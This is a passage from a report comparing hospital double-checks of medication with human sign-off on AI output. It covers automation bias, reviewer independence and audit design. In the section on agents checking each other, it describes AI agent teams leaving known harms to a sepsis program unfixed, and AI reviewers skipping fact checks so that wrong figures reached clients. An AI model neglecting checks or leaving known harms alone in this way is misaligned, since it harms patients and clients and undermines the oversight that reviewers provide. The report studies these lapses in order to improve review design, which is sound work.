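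Alsulami's pairs did as well as two independent checkers would have, but with only five misses, their true miss rate could have been anywhere from about 4% to 26%. At the upper end, dependence between the checkers would have been as strong as in the 2026 trial. Douglass's pairs did better than independent checkers would have. Neither comparison is entirely fair, because Alsulami's pairs may have had easier problems than the single checkers, and Douglass's pairs had a different drug from the single nurses.

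Cymek's letter-search experiment with hidden marks allows a better comparison, because it measured both partners' own miss rates. First checkers missed 50% of the targets and second checkers 54%, so pairs would miss 27% if their misses were unrelated. The pairs actually missed 29%, which implies that second checkers missed 58% of the targets their partners had missed, barely more than their overall 54%. People searching a blurred image may miss a target just because they didn't look in the right place, and two people are unlikely to overlook the same places every time. Two nurses checking a misleading label both look straight at it, so they are more likely to make the same mistake.

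The 66% figure depends on which errors the researchers planted, so a hospital shouldn't treat it as a fixed property of nurses. A different mixture of errors could raise or lower it even if the nurses checked in the same way. The nurses also came from only two children's hospitals, and a simulation differs from a ward in the ways described earlier. In particular, the researchers made the nurses check separately, whereas nearly all checks in ordinary practice are primed. A second nurse in ordinary practice probably misses an even larger share of what the first one missed, but no ward study has measured that share.

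## What carries over to human sign-off on AI-generated work

A doctor approving a reply that an AI system has drafted is in much the same position as a nurse who has just heard a colleague say "this is 5 units of insulin". The answer is already there, and the reviewer only has to agree with it. Sign-off, meaning a person's approval of work before anyone uses it, is therefore usually a primed check. But people can also divide the work with an AI in other ways, which correspond to other hospital roles:

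| Who does what | Closest hospital role for the person | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts and a person approves | Second checker in a primed check | The person accepts a mistake because it is already on the page |
| A person drafts and the AI reviews | First checker | The person takes less care because a review will follow |
| A person decides, then sees the AI's answer | Second checker in an independent double check | The person gives up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one |

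The comparison with nurses is this report's own. Researchers who study AI review draw on other precedents. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), for example, takes its theory from survey research, where "dependent verification" means that a second person checks how an answer was classified while seeing the first person's choice.

### Approving an answer that is already there

Researchers can test this kind of sign-off as they test nurses, by planting errors. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and modelled the errors on ones that AI language models had made. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts verified an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some that were deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI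 in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| What people reviewed | Planted error, or reviewer | Wrong AI answers that people handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions figures | Mistaken digits | 82% |
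| Emissions figures | Number from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| Emissions figures | Number that broke the definition rules | 31% |
| Teaching ratings | Rating wrong by 2 points | 29% |
| Teaching ratings | Rating wrong by 4 points | 55% |
| Mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | 20% |
| Mammograms | Very experienced radiologists | 46% |

The online workers did well when they only had to compare two numbers but badly when they had to apply a rule, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Similarly, nurses in the chemotherapy simulation caught most wrongly programmed pumps but none of the unsuitable orders. Of all the hospital findings, this one carries over most clearly to AI-generated work, and it suggests that sign-off is an unreliable way to catch faulty reasoning.

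Beck and colleagues had no group working without suggestions, so we can't tell from their figures how much the suggestions misled people and how much the task was hard. The radiologists' results are stronger evidence that suggestions mislead people. All three experience groups rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. Correct suggestions helped them, which explains some of the gap between their results with right and wrong suggestions, but it can hardly explain a fall to 20%. Wrong suggestions also made the more experienced radiologists less accurate, though by a smaller amount.

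Training does not prevent faulty AI advice from misleading doctors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose advice contained planted errors for one group but not the other. About 70% of the doctors consulted it, and the group offered faulty advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

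In Beck's experiment, people with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference, and neither did whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. Three examples may be too few to build or destroy trust, especially if people arrive with firm opinions about AI.

Some reviewers do much better. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This reduction of almost 90% is close to the figure that supporters of double-checking often cite. The reviewers probably did well because they could compare the note with what the speaker had said, and because many transcription errors produce sentences that make no sense.

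*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* finds that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used AI-drafted replies to patients, and needed to edit nearly all of those they used. But studies often measured how much the text changed, which doesn't show whether clinicians caught errors. A doctor can rewrite every sentence of a reply without noticing that it names the wrong drug.

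### Looking without seeing

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people relax when the first checker is a machine. Forty-two students looked for scratches, cracks and soldering faults in 320 blurred images of circuit boards, using a sharpening tool as in Cymek's letter-search experiments. Some students worked alone. The others were told that a robot arm called Panda had already inspected the boards, and they saw its marks. They had watched the robot at work and could hear it behind a partition, although it was not inspecting anything.

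The robot marked every defect correctly for the first three-quarters of the session, then missed 5 of the last 24. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those 5, and people working after the robot found 3.3, so the miss rate was about 15% for the first group and 34% for the second. According to the published test, chance would produce such a gap about 3% of the time, but the test appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 7%. The result is suggestive, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

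The two groups spent about the same time on each image, uncovered about the same share of it (roughly 90%), and rated their own effort similarly. Cymek and colleagues infer that people working with the robot kept moving the tool but paid less attention to what it revealed. But the study did not measure attention, and people may instead have become less willing to call something a defect when the robot had not marked it, as seemed to happen with second checkers in the letter-search experiment.

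Even with this loss, people working with the robot found far more defects than people working alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects in the session. Adding 3.3 of the remaining 5 brings the total to about 98%, assuming nobody removed a correct mark, compared with about 80% for people alone. A distracted reviewer checking a very good machine's work can therefore be safer than a careful person with no machine. The reviewer's lapse matters because nobody else will catch the errors the machine missed.

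*Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* (Brewer Gillham, 2023) reports that Linda Onnasch, the study's senior author, expects a greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little feedback. Cymek wants to test this with skilled workers in real workplaces. Until someone does, the laboratory figure is a poor guide to the size of the problem, which could be larger or smaller.

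### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Hospitals try to keep the second nurse from hearing the first nurse's dose before checking it independently. The same precaution makes sense for people reviewing AI-generated work, because AI output may influence them more if they see it first. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of product reviews had more influence when people read them before the reviews. The customers' reviews had the same influence in either order.

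In medicine, whether doctors consult the AI before or after giving their own answer has mattered less than one might expect. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors up to six difficult cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. One group could use the AI from the start. The other answered first, using ordinary reference sources, and then saw the AI's analysis and could revise.

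| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary sources only | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first and then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who used the AI from the start | 85% |

Doctors who started with the AI did 3 percentage points better than those who answered first, with a range from 1.7 points worse to 7.6 points better. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they did clearly better, by 8.9 points.

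This does not show that independence is useless. The AI alone scored 87% to 90%, better than the doctors without it, and no errors had been planted in its answers, so being drawn towards them mostly helped. Among doctors who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. Two nurses are usually about equally good at checking a syringe, but when an AI is better than its reviewer, withholding its answer sacrifices some accuracy and helps only in the minority of cases where the AI is wrong.

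Answering first also does not stop people from following the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. They moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, so an expert who began at 40% and saw the AI's 60% would typically finish near 50%. They did so whether or not this improved their accuracy, and time pressure strengthened the effect.

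The experts in *EduPanel*, by contrast, rarely revised their own ratings of the teaching videos. That protected them from the AI's errors, but they also made little use of its correct ratings. Both groups recorded their own judgement before they saw the AI's answer. If an organisation keeps that record, it can look more closely at cases where the reviewer and the AI initially disagreed by a large margin, even if the reviewer later accepts the AI's view.

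### Writing first and letting an AI review

When a person drafts and an AI reviews, the author may relax, as first checkers appeared to do in the 2026 nursing trial. No good study has tested this directly with an AI reviewer. The consultant Karen Martin, quoted on Lean Blog, says she has caught herself being less diligent as an author because an editor will read the manuscript next, but this is one person's experience with a human editor.

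Authors who rely on a good reviewer would have to become much less careful to cancel the benefit of the review. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and tested several AI systems on them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. If an author corrects everything the best system finds, the draft would need more than three times as many errors as usual before the final version was worse than an unreviewed draft written with normal care. With the worst system, an increase of about 43% would be enough. In the nursing trial, first checkers missed roughly a fifth more errors than nurses working alone, so a similar increase would not cancel the benefit of either system.

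Showing an AI reviewer the human's answer first may be the bigger risk. In one group of Everett's trial, doctors answered first, then gave their answers to the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case on its own before considering the doctor's view. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the AI's own list still included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When the AI had not seen a doctor's answers, its list included all three diagnoses from a doctor in the other group only 3% of the time. The sample had 29 cases of each kind, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

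Telling the AI to ignore the first answer thus worked about as badly as the policy against sharing the dose did with nurses in Sydney. The problem is much easier to fix with AI, however. A nurse has to avoid mentioning the dose while asking a colleague for help, but software can send the AI the case without the draft and compare the two answers afterwards.

### Machines that check medicines

An AI can also take over part of the hospital check. Lean Blog retells an anonymous nurse's story, which it cannot verify, about a nurse who had to give two units of insulin under the skin and a diuretic into a vein. The nurse scanned both vials but drew each drug into the syringe meant for the other. A colleague then correctly checked the patient, the order, the blood sugar and the label on the insulin vial, and signed. The patient received a whole vial of insulin into a vein and recovered after intensive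 care.

The scanner and the colleague correctly passed everything they checked. The error happened between the scan and the signature, while the drug was being drawn from the vial. *Low-cost head-mounted camera system for medication-error detection* describes a device that monitors this step. An AI model reads the labels on the vial and syringe through a camera on the user's head. In tests on 253 correct preparations and 165 swaps, it had a reported sensitivity of 99.6% (the share of swaps detected) and specificity of 98.8% (the share of correct preparations not flagged). No whole number of swaps out of 165 gives 99.6%, so the two rates or the two counts may be reversed.

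Either way the device performed very well, but swaps are far rarer in practice. If 1 preparation in 1,000 involves a swap, these rates imply between 4 and 12 false alarms for each real one. A nurse responding to these alarms would then be a second checker who usually finds nothing wrong, and might learn to dismiss them.

Experiments with pharmacists face the same difficulty. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, pharmacists compare images of filled prescriptions with reference images, with help from an AI that sometimes gives bad advice. In each set of 100 prescriptions, 24 are filled incorrectly. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* cites real error rates that "can exceed 1%". Errors are so frequent in the experiment that pharmacists have a reason to keep looking, as nurses do in the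 simulations.

Another trial, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, tracks pharmacists' eyes while they check 100 prescriptions without AI and 100 with it. One version of the display shows how much the AI's predictions vary, so that pharmacists can see how uncertain they are. Eye-tracking can show whether someone skips the pill image and reads only the AI's result. But the circuit-board experiment suggests that people can look everywhere they should and still miss the fault.

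### When AI agents check each other

Organisations increasingly have several AI agents work together, but adding agents does not guarantee more checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers. In one task, they had to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both, so the agents had to choose between the two targets.

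All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five tested, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points with the next two models and 5 or less with the others. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview.

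The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. Single agents scored 24 points higher on average. In the statistical analysis, allowing for whether anyone had tested the complete program reduced the gap to 18 points, allowing for whether anyone had noticed harm reduced it to 17, and allowing for whether anyone had tried to fix the harm reduced it to 4.

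Agents in teams did check less, but more of the gap came from leaving known problems alone. This looks more like a junior nurse who sees a wrong dose and says nothing than a nurse who stops reading labels. The agents may also have been following instructions, since each had been given only one part of the program. The analysis does not prove cause, because the researchers did not assign these behaviours at random and used another AI model to classify them. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

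Requiring a reviewer to approve each part did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat did not reliably help either. In the most dependable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and one agent became safety lead, with authority to change any file. Having a safety lead alone helped less consistently. A similar remedy might plausibly work for people, since Cymek's participants checked better when they expected individual feedback. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested the remedy only on AI agents, so their results are weak evidence about human teams.

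*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a more direct test of trust, apparently with AI models as the reviewers. When the reviewers were told that the drafter made errors 3% of the time, though the true rate was 30%, they looked up no facts in 29 of 40 reviews. When told the true rate, they looked up at least one fact in every review. Wrong figures reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs in the first group and none in the second. Skipping checks saved 21 minutes a draft, but the experiment assumed that each escaped error wasted 600 minutes, an average of 135 minutes a draft.

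The paper also cites work by Alexopoulos and colleagues on AI code review, in which removing misleading information restored the reviewer's ability to find errors, but warning the reviewer about it did not. Hospitals can likewise either tell the second nurse to be careful or withhold the dose the first nurse calculated.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Two nurses often miss the same errors, but an AI works differently from a person and might make different mistakes. If so, a person reviewing the AI's work would miss a smaller share of its errors than a second nurse misses of the first nurse's.

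The best evidence on human sign-off is discouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment in which 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses in some consultations and ran unseen in the rest. When the AI's leading suggestions were wrong, doctors gave a matching wrong diagnosis 56% of the time if they could see the suggestions and 39% of the time if they could not. A gap that size would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

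The 39% measures shared error without any influence. The study's design probably raised it, because the cases were unusually difficult and the AI had only the doctor's conversation with the patient to work from. If the doctor never asked about a symptom, neither had that information, much as two nurses can both misread a badly written 3. An AI working from the full record might share fewer of the doctor's mistakes. Even in this study, seeing the AI's suggestions raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62% to 75%.

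Human and AI checkers probably also share a difficulty in spotting omissions. In Litvak's experiment, every AI system missed the same seven planted errors, all of which were made by deleting information from a paper. *For the record* notes that clinicians may also find omissions in AI-drafted notes particularly hard to spot, since nothing on the page is wrong. A fluent draft could make this worse by seeming complete. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that confident language encourages people to accept mistakes, but found no study that tested this directly.

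A hospital cannot call five more nurses to every dose, but a fresh attempt by an AI costs very little. Litvak's systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, compared with 71 for the best single system. Using them all would combine their false alarms, which he did not count. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial that used extra models to guide the human reviewer. Seventy-two doctors trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and three of the cases came with planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, averaged from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the ratings.

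Because AI drafts take little effort to produce, reviewers also have more of them to check. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, 100 notes take seven and a half hours to edit, and software can produce them in far less time. The number of patients on a ward limits how many doses need checking, but nothing similar limits an AI's output. If a person is required to read everything it produces, they can soon end up signing work they haven't read.

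Finally, a dose either matches the prescription or doesn't, but much AI work has no such standard. Everett's graders relied on their own expert opinion for everything except the final diagnosis, and the agents building the sepsis program had to choose between cost and missed cases with no correct balance to aim for. The hospital evidence applies best to the parts of a draft that someone can compare with a source, such as a figure, a date or a quotation. It applies much less to judging whether an argument is sound or a plan is wise.

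### Designing a sign-off

Anyone designing a sign-off should record what the reviewer did as well as the signature. The evidence against relying on signatures alone is strong, since second nurses in Sydney nearly always took part but almost never checked independently. It is less certain what else to record. A log of opened sources would have identified the reviewers in *Counting the Bandages* who looked nothing up, but a log of time and mouse movements would not have identified the students who missed defects when working after the robot. The most useful record is probably the reviewer's own answer, the AI's answer, and which one was used when they differed.

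The nursing simulations give good evidence that planted errors can measure how well a check works. There is less evidence that they make people more careful, though airports use them for that reason, and Cymek's experiments suggest that individual feedback would help. *Counting the Bandages* cites a warning by Kumar and colleagues that planted errors can overstate detection. They should therefore resemble mistakes the AI has really made, and include omissions and misapplied rules as well as wrong digits. They should also be rare, and someone must remove them before the work goes out. If reviewers caught 70% of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate could still be about 13 points higher or lower. The organisation would need to repeat the measurement whenever it changed the model, because Srinivasan's results varied so much between models and tasks.

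Moderate evidence supports having the reviewer produce key values before seeing the draft. The nursing trial found a benefit from independent double checks, and the rail experiment found them more accurate than collaborative ones. Neither study involved AI, and Everett's trial found no overall gain from answering first. The case is strongest for a few values the reviewer can work out from the source, such as a dose, a total or a deadline, and weak for open-ended judgements.

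Beck and colleagues required some workers to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers accepted more wrong figures, presumably because agreeing took less effort, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. Asking workers for their own figure every time, before they see the AI's, would remove the incentive to agree.

The case for reserving full review for a few high-risk steps rests more on reasoning than on trials. Swiss nurses said they were more vigilant when a drug required a double check, and it is well documented that checking everything takes a lot of time. But the few hospital studies of selective checking found no clear benefit. The argument is stronger for AI work, because the volume of output makes it impractical to review everything fully, and the traffic-light trial gives some direct support for directing reviewers'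 attention to doubtful cases.

Someone must then decide which steps can go without review. An absence of complaints is poor evidence that a step is safe to leave unreviewed, as it was when hospitals dropped the second nurse's check. *Counting the Bandages* proposes dividing 3 by the highest acceptable error rate to find how many careful audits must turn up no errors. If an organisation can tolerate 1 error in 100, it needs about 300 clean audits of that kind of task. For 1 in 10,000, which is closer to what an opioid pump would require, it needs about 30,000, so keeping the reviewer is probably easier.
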